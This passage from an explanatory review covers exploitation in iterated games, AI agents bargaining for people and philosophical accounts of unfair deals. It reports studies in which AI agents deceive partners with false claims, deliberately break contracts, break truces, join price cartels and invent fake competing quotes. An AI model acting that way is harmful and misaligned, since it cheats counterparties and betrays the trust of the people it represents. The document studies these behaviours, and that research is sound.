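In the second stage, only the extortioner could learn from one game to the next, while the frozen agent could adapt only during a game. The extortioner trained with the standard method averaged about 1.25. An agent can get that much in this game only if its partner averages 0.5 or less, so its gain over the floor was at least two and a half times its partner's. The extortioner trained with the simulation method averaged only about 0.9, less than it would have received from mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues suggest that its frozen partner may have been harder to exploit, or that the extortioner trained with the standard method may have learned a better way to exploit its partner.

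As in the model of hosts and microbes, the side that adapted faster ended up with the smaller share. Cooperation in the mixed population depended on both sides being able to shape each other. Weis and colleagues don't report training a new agent against a frozen copy of one of the final, cooperative agents, which would show how well the cooperative agent holds up against an opponent it can't influence in return. There is some reason to expect it would do poorly, because half of the agents' games rewarded them for finding the best response to a fixed strategy, and the best response to a fixed extortioner is to cooperate in every round. In this game, an extortioner with a factor of 3 would then average 1.29 and leave its partner 0.43.

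Weis and colleagues see their result as a promising route to cooperation between foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI agents, because these models already learn from what they read during a conversation. But companies usually keep a deployed model's weights fixed for some time, and anyone who can train another agent against the model during that time is in the extortioner's position.

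### Identical learners can settle on an unequal split

One player can exploit another even when both have the same abilities. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) studies two naive learners with the same learning rule and the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player's strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for when the other player has just cooperated and one for when it has just defected. Each player keeps adjusting its own probabilities in the direction that raises its payoff.

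Some pairs ended in full cooperation and some in full defection, but many came to rest at an unequal split. Their equations allow, for example, the following stable pair (the numbers are a calculation from the published formulas):

| | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 53% | 10% | 3.12 |
| Exploited player | 98% | 51% | 1.62 |

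The exploiter gets more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, while the exploited player gets much less than 3 but more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Neither can raise its payoff by changing its own two probabilities, so further learning doesn't change their strategies.

The exploited player could punish defection more severely. This would lower its own payoff at first, but defecting would become less profitable for the exploiter, which might then learn to cooperate more. A naive learner doesn't account for this because it assumes the other player's strategy is fixed. LOLA's second term is meant to capture this effect.

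Small initial differences can determine who exploits whom. In one set of simulations, Fujimoto and Kaneko raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 3.25. The first player always began close to tit for tat, cooperating 90% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 10% of the time after its opponent defected. The second player also began by cooperating 90% of the time after its opponent cooperated, and Fujimoto and Kaneko varied only how often it initially cooperated after its opponent defected.

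| Second player's initial cooperation after defection | Final result |
|---|---|
| 10% | Full cooperation |
| 25% | The first player exploits the second |
| 65% | Full cooperation, after a period of exploitation |
| 70% | The second player exploits the first |

At 25%, both players first become more cooperative. The second player then forgives so readily that the first begins to defect, and the second responds by forgiving even more. At 65%, the first player exploits the second so much that the second starts to punish it, which brings both back to cooperation. At 70%, the punishment goes too far, and the second player ends up exploiting the first. An observer who saw only the final split could easily look for a difference in skill or power that never existed.

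This kind of stable exploitation requires that a player gain more from defecting when the other cooperates than when the other defects. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gains are 2 and 1. In the games that Foerster and colleagues and Weis and colleagues used, both gains are exactly 1. With those payoffs, even Fujimoto and Kaneko's naive learners would have ended at full cooperation or full defection. So this form of exploitation couldn't have lasted in the experiments where mutual shaping produced an equal split. Repeating them with the standard payoffs would be a harder test of mutual shaping.

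In the example above, the exploited player could raise its average from 1.62 to 1.71 by alternating between cooperation and defection, but only if it remembered its own last move. In *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning*, Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021) matched a learner that remembers both players' last moves against one that remembers only its opponent's. The better-informed learner earned more against a fixed strategy. But when both players learned, it was usually the one exploited, because it used the extra information to become more forgiving of defection.

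### Paying back good and bad treatment

Zhou and colleagues developed a defence that doesn't require a model of how the opponent learns. Their agents, called Reciprocators, receive an extra reward for treating the opponent as it has treated them. After each move by the opponent, the Reciprocator estimates how much better or worse off it is than if the opponent had behaved as usual. It adds this estimate to a running balance and subtracts its own effect on the opponent, estimated in the same way. The extra reward in each round is the balance multiplied by the Reciprocator's current effect on the opponent, so the Reciprocator gains from helping the opponent when the balance is positive and from hurting it when the balance is negative.

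Naive learners cooperated with Reciprocators, averaging −1.06 to the Reciprocators' −1.03. M-FOS had taken 92% of the surplus against a naive learner but took about 52% against a Reciprocator, averaging −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. M-FOS tries to maximize its own payoff and was free to take a moderate excess, so the matchup tests for exploitation as well as constant defection. Zhou and colleagues ran it only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they could calculate payoffs exactly. In more complex games, training M-FOS against Reciprocators would have taken too much computation.

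The defence has a gap because the Reciprocator measures an opponent's effect by comparing each move with what the opponent usually does. When a naive learner became predictable, its measured effect fell to zero, and the Reciprocator was no longer rewarded for treating it well. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the learner until the balance pushed it back towards cooperation, and the cycle started again. By the same formula, an opponent that took too much in a completely predictable way would also have no measured effect. The Reciprocator would then rely on its ordinary reward and respond like the naive learners that M-FOS exploited easily.

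### A cooperator that can switch to punishment

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that can't see the other player's rewards. It learns how much each combination of moves is worth to itself, predicts how the other player will respond, and estimates that player's payoff by swapping the roles. The cooperative version adds this estimate to its own expected payoff when choosing a move.

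An agent that only does this is easy to exploit. The table lists its results against an opponent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, to maximize its own reward. In the traveller's dilemma, both players name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.

| Game | Payoff to each for full cooperation | Cooperative agent | PPO |
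|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 10 | 4.9 | 8.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting would have guaranteed the agent 1, so it fell below its floor.

The full method adds a second policy that subtracts the other player's estimated payoff instead of adding it, so the agent tries to harm the other player. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how far the other player's moves fall short of what the agent expects from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the harmful policy for a set number of rounds, then resets the total to zero and cooperates again. This resembles Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT, but the agent adds up its own losses instead of the opponent's gains.

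With switching, the two players' combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 when PPO played itself. Only mutual cooperation gives a total of 6, so both sides must have received almost exactly their fair share of 3. The stag hunt gave a similar result. In the traveller's dilemma, the total reached 19.3 out of 20 when the agent had learned both policies beforehand and 16.8 when it learned them during play.

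PPO was the only other learning method that Morri and colleagues used as an opponent. It could have learned to take moderately more than its fair share, but in the prisoner's dilemma it evidently found no way of doing so that increased its payoff. Whether such a way exists depends on the settings. A defector gains 1 from each defection against a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of punishment. If the threshold allows n defections before a punishment of K rounds, the defector comes out ahead whenever n is greater than 2K. For example, one round of punishment would be too little to offset the gain from four defections.

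Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, but only picking apples earns a reward. Players can also zap each other out of action for five rounds. The agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training when it could switch, compared with 11,000 in cooperative play with a copy of itself. The average total payoff was 16 with switching and 18 with the purely cooperative version, though the results varied too much between runs to rank the two. It is also harder to say who exploits whom in this game, because the highest total payoff may require one player to do all the cleaning and earn nothing.

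### Language models trained to reciprocate

The experiments in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* apply opponent shaping to language models, which are far too large for LOLA's calculation. When the researchers trained several models by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each rewarded only for its own payoff, all of them became greedy. The researchers then used a method called advantage alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage alignment adds a second term, proportional to

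A₂ × (the discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages),

where A₂ is the opponent's advantage from the agent's action. If the game has gone well for the agent so far, training reinforces actions that help the opponent. If it has gone badly, training reinforces actions that hurt it. The method needs the opponent's rewards during training but not afterwards.

In the main test game, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the roles vary from round to round. Each player knows only part of what determines the roles, so they exchange messages before claiming coins. If the claims exceed ten coins, the players receive coins in proportion to what they claimed. Honest players who give all the coins to whoever values them more average 50 each, while a player who always claims everything is guaranteed an average of at least 27.5.

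| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage alignment | Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The aligned agents stay close to their floor against greedy opponents, but they take more than their partners when those partners cooperate. This imbalance may be partly because two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. If those two behaved like the greedy agents in the table, the other six and their cooperative partners would each have averaged about 43. The method therefore seems to produce either a fairly even-handed agent or an exploiter, depending on the run. It also failed on a second model family, Olmo, where all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

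The table covers only greedy and cooperative opponents, but another experiment allowed for subtler ones. The researchers froze a model and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible from it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025 set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to take a growing share. One of its tricks was to falsely claim that scissors beat rock, so that it appeared to be the player who valued the coins more, and the model accepted this. Against frozen agents trained with advantage alignment, the new agent found no profitable way to cheat and learned to cooperate.

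Of the defences described here, this one was tested most directly against an opponent seeking moderately more than a fair share. That test corresponds to the stage in which Weis and colleagues' frozen agent gave in. However, the frozen agents had an advantage because their opponent had to adapt. A fixed extortioner would not adapt, and tit for tat, which the aligned agents' behaviour resembles, ends up at mutual defection against such an opponent.

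## AI agents that bargain for people

Most of the agents described so far played for points. When an agent buys or sells for a person, that person bears any loss and may never see the negotiation that caused it.

### A market where Claude did the haggling

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a week-long market in which AI agents traded employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which Anthropic adjusted for purchases and sales and paid out afterwards as a gift card.

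Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Anthropic honoured only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants didn't learn which market counted, or how the four differed, until they completed a survey.

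The estimates of Opus's advantage rely on the mixed markets because those were the only ones where some people had the weaker agent. Anthropic gives a p-value for each estimate, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the models performed equally well. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from those p-values.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Approximate range | p-value |
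|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the same item, for 44 items that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | $0.90 to $6.40 | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus sells, from all 782 deals | $2.68 higher | $0.30 to $5.10 | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus buys, from all 782 deals | $2.45 lower | $0.50 to $4.40 | 0.015 |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.9 to 3.3 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | −0.2 to 13.5 | 0.057 |

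The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a difference of $2.50 per deal is substantial, though the estimates are imprecise. They may also be too high, because the agents chose which deals to make and, as Anthropic notes, Opus may have found better opportunities. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18, and to other Opus agents for $18.63. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of having a Haiku buyer, so part of it probably comes from differences in the items sold.

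A lower price isn't necessarily less fair. In one case, an owner sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and for $65 through Opus. Suppose the owner would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $70 (these limits are invented). If both value money equally, the Nash rule puts the fair price halfway between, at $50. The Haiku sale would give the buyer four fifths of the surplus, while the Opus sale would give the owner seven eighths, making it slightly more lopsided.

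### Losses that people did not notice

Of the 69 participants, 61 began the survey, which showed them their results in all four markets and asked them to rank these from best to worst. Opus had represented 28 people in one mixed market and Haiku had represented them in the other. Seventeen of them preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.345). On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

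Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but its survey of 28 people was too small to show that they couldn't tell at all. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) preferred their Opus results, and at least 20 would have had to for the preference to be statistically significant. If 61% of all users preferred their Opus results, a survey of this size would fail to detect it about five times out of six.

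The losses were also easy to overlook. In the market that counted, the average participant took part in about five deals. Losing about $2.50 on each would cost about $13, spread over items as different as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Losses would be even harder to notice in a real market, where people would see only one outcome instead of the four these participants could compare. Most participants liked the service, and 46% said they would pay for it.

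Newer models have since overtaken both Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. One of them was released on 24 July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*). The dollar figures are therefore weak evidence about today's agents, but people may still end up with agents of unequal quality.

### Three explanations for a bad deal

An agent may get a bad deal because the other side bargains better, for instance by judging more accurately how much a buyer would pay. It may also give value away because its training rewarded agreeableness, or the other side may deliberately exploit it. A stronger model would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the others, and better training for the agent wouldn't stop an opponent from breaking a contract after the goods arrived.

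Anthropic assigned the models in Project Deal at random, so the experiment shows that the choice of model affected the results. But the effect could come from differences between Opus and Haiku in skill, in how readily they concede, or in both. Haiku listed a lab-grown ruby at $40 and dropped to $35 when a buyer haggled. Opus listed the same ruby at $60, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku may have misjudged the ruby's value or conceded too readily.

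Some participants had told their agents to bargain aggressively, which had no significant effect on what buyers paid or whether items sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. This suggests that how aggressively an agent bargained mattered less than its ability. But participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker than the one between models. The prices also don't show whether any Opus agent recognized a weaker opponent and changed its approach.

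### Models that give value away

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people with two language models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a program written for the game, in which groups of three traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. Each player made three proposals, and people kept their gains as real money.

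The specialized program was a Bayesian agent, meaning it assigned probabilities to the other players' possible values and updated them after each response. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Groups of these agents achieved 74–80% of the highest possible total gain, even though the other players often rejected their proposals. People and GPT-4o achieved 54–69%, and Gemini 42–45%.

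People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models sometimes offered up to five chips for one. Such an offer isn't always generous, since five chips worth 10 cents each are worth less than one worth $1. But the models tended to gain little from their proposals, and they lost money on them more often than people did on theirs. Other models readily accepted these offers.

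The paper suggests that caution, a learned dislike of unequal outcomes and training on cooperative conversations may all contribute to this behaviour. Poor planning could also contribute, because the models often traded away chips they needed for a better deal later. Each group contained only one kind of player, so whatever a language model gave away went to another copy of the same model. The experiment therefore shows that the models tend to concede, but not why they do or how much an exploitative opponent could gain.

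*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a later study, tested whether agents can use what they know about the other side. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car and had to agree on ten terms, including the price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A seller that knows the buyer cares most about the warranty should be able to offer a better one in return for a higher price.

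In the table below, a score of 0 means the agent would have done as well by walking away, and a score of 1 means it got its ideal contract. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's average | Seller's average | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
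| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. Judging by the published standard errors, the buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. The small spread of the scores implies that the averages leave out failed negotiations. If we count those as 0, giving the seller this information lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's at about 0.56.

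In its written reasoning, the model usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation, and even agents without the list guessed them better than chance. But when agents made concessions, they rarely got anything they valued in return. When the buyer and seller wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases, and the seller didn't get a noticeably higher price for giving in.

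In the negotiations over sedans, the final price was much more strongly correlated with the first price either side named than with how much the price mattered to them. An opponent might therefore gain by opening with an extreme offer. However, Cosentino and colleagues didn't test this tactic, and they didn't assign the opening prices at random, so the opening price may not have influenced the final price.

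A general tendency to please can't fully explain these results. The same model played both roles, but it moved towards what it thought the other side wanted as a seller and away from it as a buyer. It may have learned from its training data that salespeople accommodate customers. In another test, Cosentino and colleagues required each agent to name something to demand in return before it conceded anything. Among informed agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. If the agents had only been too polite to ask for anything, this instruction should have helped more. At least part of the problem seems to be that they lack skill in planning a series of trades over several turns.

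Other experiments have found agents that don't use an advantage. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers got about half the surplus in situations where a standard model of alternating offers gives them only 13–20%, because the seller's position is so strong. A person represented by such a seller could have earned more, but wasn't exploited if a roughly equal split counts as fair.

Conceding more doesn't reliably produce more deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models, each playing both buyer and seller. The cautious buyer that conceded the most got the smallest share of the surplus and completed the fewest deals.

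*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that before further training, the less-informed side took most of the surplus, although theory predicts that the better-informed side will. Training a model to maximize its own payoff made it a stronger negotiator but less honest, both as a buyer and as a seller. When a single model learned to play both sides, the result favoured one side, and their combined payoff was lower than before training. A company that used this training to make its agent less generous could end up with one that deceives its customers.

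### Agents that take advantage on purpose

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested whether AI models would exploit a partner that keeps its promises. In their main simulation, a contract between a caterer and a customer sets prices, deliveries and payments over 11 weeks. Payment weeks alternate with production weeks, and nothing forces either side to comply. The models' partner was a program that followed the contract until the other side broke it, then stopped dealing. The models were given 180 prepared contracts, rather than negotiating their own, and were told to maximize their own payoff.

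The contract provides a clear standard because it specifies what each side owes. The table compares three models with a program that complies as long as its partner does. A customer's score includes its initial budget, while a supplier's score is its profit.

| Agent | Score as customer | Score as supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first as supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant program | 343.8 | 49.0 | 2.8% |
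| Claude Opus 5 | 347.1 | 53.9 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 355.8 | 40.7 | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 366.1 | 54.7 | 28.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most as a customer and broke the contract first in 90% of those games, typically by refusing to make the last payment after receiving all the goods. The supplier then had no deliveries left to withhold in retaliation, just as nobody can punish a defection in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

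Several results suggest that many of these breaches were deliberate. The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so inability to comply doesn't explain the pattern. A preliminary analysis of their written reasoning, assisted by a language model, classified 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of the suppliers'. In one game, Claude Opus 5 made its deliveries at first, but later stopped and forfeited the remaining payments because they no longer covered the cost of the ingredients.

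When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. This is the strongest evidence that the models had the skill to comply, since an instruction wouldn't help this much if they lacked it. The breaches weren't necessarily malicious, because the original prompt asked only for the highest payoff. With both additions to the prompt, the models generally earned no more than the compliant program as customers, and clearly less as suppliers. A person who wants the most profitable agent therefore has a reason to leave these additions out.

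The same models protected themselves fairly well when their partner was a program that broke the contract immediately. They stopped complying in 89.5–100% of the games in which this partner cheated them. GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing as a supplier, while Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 on average before it stopped. But a partner that contributes nothing is easy to recognize, and the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to a customer who pays most of each bill but withholds a little each time.

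Simulated businesses provide less controlled examples. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, managing prices and stock and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

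Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts would be easier to compare alongside the number of truces each model joined, since a model that joins more has more chances to break one. It is also harder to say who is exploiting whom when a truce is over prices. If one side cuts its prices, a competitor that keeps its own high loses sales, but customers benefit from the lower price.

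Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports clearer signs of intent in Claude Fable 5, another of Anthropic's models. The model planned to supply a competitor wholesale and then dictate the competitor's prices, and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Futurism reported that an earlier Claude model had sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. These incidents show that models can form and pursue exploitative plans, but not how often they do so or how much the plans add to their profits.

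Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier models but earned less. The two changes may be related, but the comparison can't establish this because the models differ in many other ways.

Some of these tactics depend on the other side being too trusting. For example, Opus 5 and Fable 5 both invented lower quotes from competing suppliers to get a better price. This deliberate strategy works only because the victim lacks a skill, so two of the explanations can apply to the same deal.

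Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested how well models detect this kind of lying. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, which the agent could detect only by noticing contradictions. When that rate was higher, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while the more capable Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

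Making agents more suspicious would create a different problem, because they sometimes need to believe a partner who contradicts what everyone else seems to know. This was true in another of the experiments, where groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and each agent also knew something that the others didn't. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Anthropic points out that people in human markets don't have to rely entirely on their own judgement of whom to believe, because reputations and courts deter lying. AI agents don't yet have equivalents.

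## How to tell an unequal agreement from an exploitative one

The broken folding bike in Anthropic's market sold for $38 through one agent and for $65 through another. Given the price limits assumed earlier, both sales left the owner and the buyer better off than no sale. To decide whether either sale was exploitative, we need a definition of exploitation and a way for an outside observer to recognize it.

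### Deals that help both sides and still exploit one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Some exploitation, such as slavery, harms its victims, but philosophers have paid more attention to cases where the victim gains. In a standard example, a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both parties benefit, since the hiker would rather lose $1,000 than die, but the hiker still does worse than at a fair price.

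These two comparisons resemble those of an agent's payoff with its floor and with its fair share. The hiker is better off than with no deal but worse off than with a fair one. Here too, identifying the fair deal requires a standard, and an equal split of the surplus works badly. Suppose the hiker values survival at $1 million and the water costs the seller almost nothing. At a price of $1,000, the hiker keeps 99.9% of the surplus, so by this standard the hiker is exploiting the seller.

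An equal split would put the price at $500,000, which is 500 times the price that already seems outrageous. If we measure payoffs in dollars, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all select that equal split. The utilitarian rule doesn't select a price, because the total payoff is the same at all of them.

The problem comes from the disagreement values, because the hiker dies without a deal. In the encyclopedia's milder example, a traveller needs cash after a burglary and has only a phone left to sell. The phone might sell for $1,000 with more time, but the only buyer nearby will pay at most $200, and the traveller is desperate enough to accept $100. The Nash rule sets the price at $150, so the burglary lowers the "fair" price.

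### The price in a competitive market

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is what the goods would bring in a hypothetical competitive market, where both sides are well informed and neither is under undue pressure. This standard doesn't depend on how desperate the victim is, because competing sellers would charge the hiker about as much as anyone else. John Locke made a similar argument in the 17th century. He thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. But a merchant could charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because everyone there was bidding for it.

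Under Wertheimer's standard, we would judge the price of the folding bike by what similar broken bikes sell for, not by the owner's and the buyer's private limits, which are often harder to find out. The standard is less useful when there are no similar deals. In Bach or Stravinsky, the two players want to go to a concert with each other, so there are no deals with competing partners to show what a player would normally get for giving way.

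The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions the conditions on information and pressure. Someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and professors earn a living by knowing more than their students, yet neither case seems unfair. A rescuer who charges a drowning person $100,000 does seem to exploit them. The strength and source of the pressure both appear to matter, so we need some view about justice to decide which pressures the hypothetical market should exclude.

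Kuyumcuoğlu points out in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Wertheimer judges a deal only by its terms, not by how well off the parties are otherwise. The philosopher Ruth Sample criticizes his account as conservative because it relies on markets. Each of the main alternatives also has difficult cases.

| Standard | A deal is unfair if | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Equal surplus | one side gets most of the gains | The hiker gets 99.9% of the gains |
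| Basic needs | one side profits while the other's basic needs remain unmet | A rich person sells a yacht to another for far too little |
| Past injustice | one side gains more because of an earlier injustice | The hiker got lost through poor planning, and nobody had wronged them |
| Competitive market | the price differs from the one in a fair market | The market wage is too low to live on |

Benjamin Ferguson argues that A exploits B if A gains unfairly from B and believes, or ought to believe, that these gains wrong B. The words "ought to believe" cover people such as slaveholders who ignored the evidence against their views. Ferguson requires more than unfairness because he thinks that, on the leading theories, most transactions are probably unfair to someone, and often nobody can tell to whom. It would be odd to blame either party in such a case.

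By this definition, an opponent who makes a demand knowing it is unfair is an exploiter, but one who sincerely and reasonably thinks the same demand is fair is not.

### Can a deal that helps both sides be worse than no deal?

Wertheimer also formulated a well-known defence of exploitative deals, the *nonworseness claim*, although he rejected it. Suppose A has every right not to deal with B, but an unfair deal would benefit both and B would prefer it to no deal. It then seems that the unfair deal can't be morally worse than no deal.

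The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has used this reasoning to defend price gouging. A trader who brings in generators after a disaster and sells them at inflated prices helps some people, while most of us help nobody and usually aren't blamed for it.

One reply accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, that people who stay at home deserve more blame than they get. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) instead denies that benefit and consent settle the question. Showing that a deal is beneficial doesn't answer the complaint that it is unfair. Someone could defend a beneficial deal that one side was forced into in the same way, and few people would accept that defence.

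Faraci also distinguishes the choices open to an employer from those open to outsiders. In his example, an employer could afford to pay a worker a decent wage but pays too little to live on, and the worker has no better option. If any interference would lead the employer to withdraw the offer, outsiders can choose only between this job and no job, so they should leave the arrangement alone. But the employer can also choose to pay more, and so may be acting wrongly even if outsiders shouldn't interfere.

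Zwolinski asks why dealing with someone should create a duty to treat them better when there was no duty to deal with them. Such a duty seems to penalize people for doing more than morality requires. He and Benjamin Powell add that a worker who prefers a bad job to none can waive any such duty. The strength of that argument depends on how much a waiver counts when the worker's only alternative is destitution.

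Another reply to the nonworseness claim, which compares an unfair deal with no deal, is that refusing or banning the unfair deal sometimes leads to a better one. Suppose a worker produces $10 of value an hour for an employer, would accept anything above $2, and gets $3. If a law required at least $6, the employer would still make $4 an hour and would have a reason to keep the worker. But in a highly competitive market, the employer might have no profit to give up, and the worker could lose the job.

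An agent that accepts every offer above its floor acts as if refusing would always mean no deal, and so gives up its leverage over an exploiter. The nonworseness claim is strongest when an agent faces a single final offer and weakest when its answer affects later offers.

### How strategic players imitate stubborn ones

Even with an agreed standard of fairness, Ferguson's condition depends on what the other side believes, and players have reasons to hide their beliefs. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model two players who must divide a pie of size 1. Some players are *stubborn* and always insist on a fixed share. The others are *strategic*, meaning they want the highest payoff they can get and can pretend to be stubborn.

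Suppose Row demands a share a and Column demands b, where a + b is more than 1. Either can concede at any time. If Row concedes, Column gets b and Row gets 1 − b. Row discounts future payoffs at a rate r, so a delayed agreement is worth less to it. Abreu and Gul show that when both players can make offers frequently, a player who reveals that it is strategic concedes almost immediately. The players are therefore in a war of attrition, where each hopes the other will concede first.

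How fast must Column concede to keep Row willing to wait? If Row waits a short time dt, it delays a payoff of 1 − b, which costs it r(1 − b)dt. Column concedes during that time with probability λdt, where λ is Column's concession rate. Row then gets a instead of 1 − b, a gain of a + b − 1. Row is indifferent between waiting and conceding when these balance:

λ = r(1 − b)/(a + b − 1).

A strategic Row would give in at once if Column conceded more slowly than this, and would prefer to keep waiting if Column conceded faster. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives Row's rate.

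Now let both players demand 0.6, with a discount rate of 0.1 and a 0.05 probability that any given player is stubborn. Each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 per period, so the probability that a given player hasn't conceded by time t is e^(−0.2t). This probability can't fall below 0.05, because stubborn players never concede. It reaches 0.05 at t = ln(20)/0.2, or about 15 periods, by which time every strategic player would have conceded.

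A strategic player can do no better than concede immediately, which gives an expected payoff of 0.4. Splitting the pie equally at the start would have given each strategic player 0.5. Almost all of the loss comes from delay, because two stubborn players meet only once in 400 games.

When the standoff ends in agreement, the winner gets 0.6 and the loser 0.4. The same numbers imply that the winner is truly stubborn in only about 10% of these agreements. Suppose stubborn players sincerely and reasonably think they deserve 0.6, while strategic players know that an equal split would be fair. By Ferguson's definition, about 90% of the agreements would then be exploitative, even though the demands, the waiting and the final shares can be identical to those in the other 10%.

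A reputation for stubbornness is also valuable. If Column thinks there is a 10% rather than 5% chance that Row is stubborn, a strategic Column must concede immediately often enough that the overall probability of an immediate concession is 1/2. Row's expected payoff rises to 0.5, while Column's stays at 0.4.

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) tested the model in the laboratory by introducing stubborn types. Participants imitated these types, as the theory predicts.

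### Would the opponent accept the reverse?

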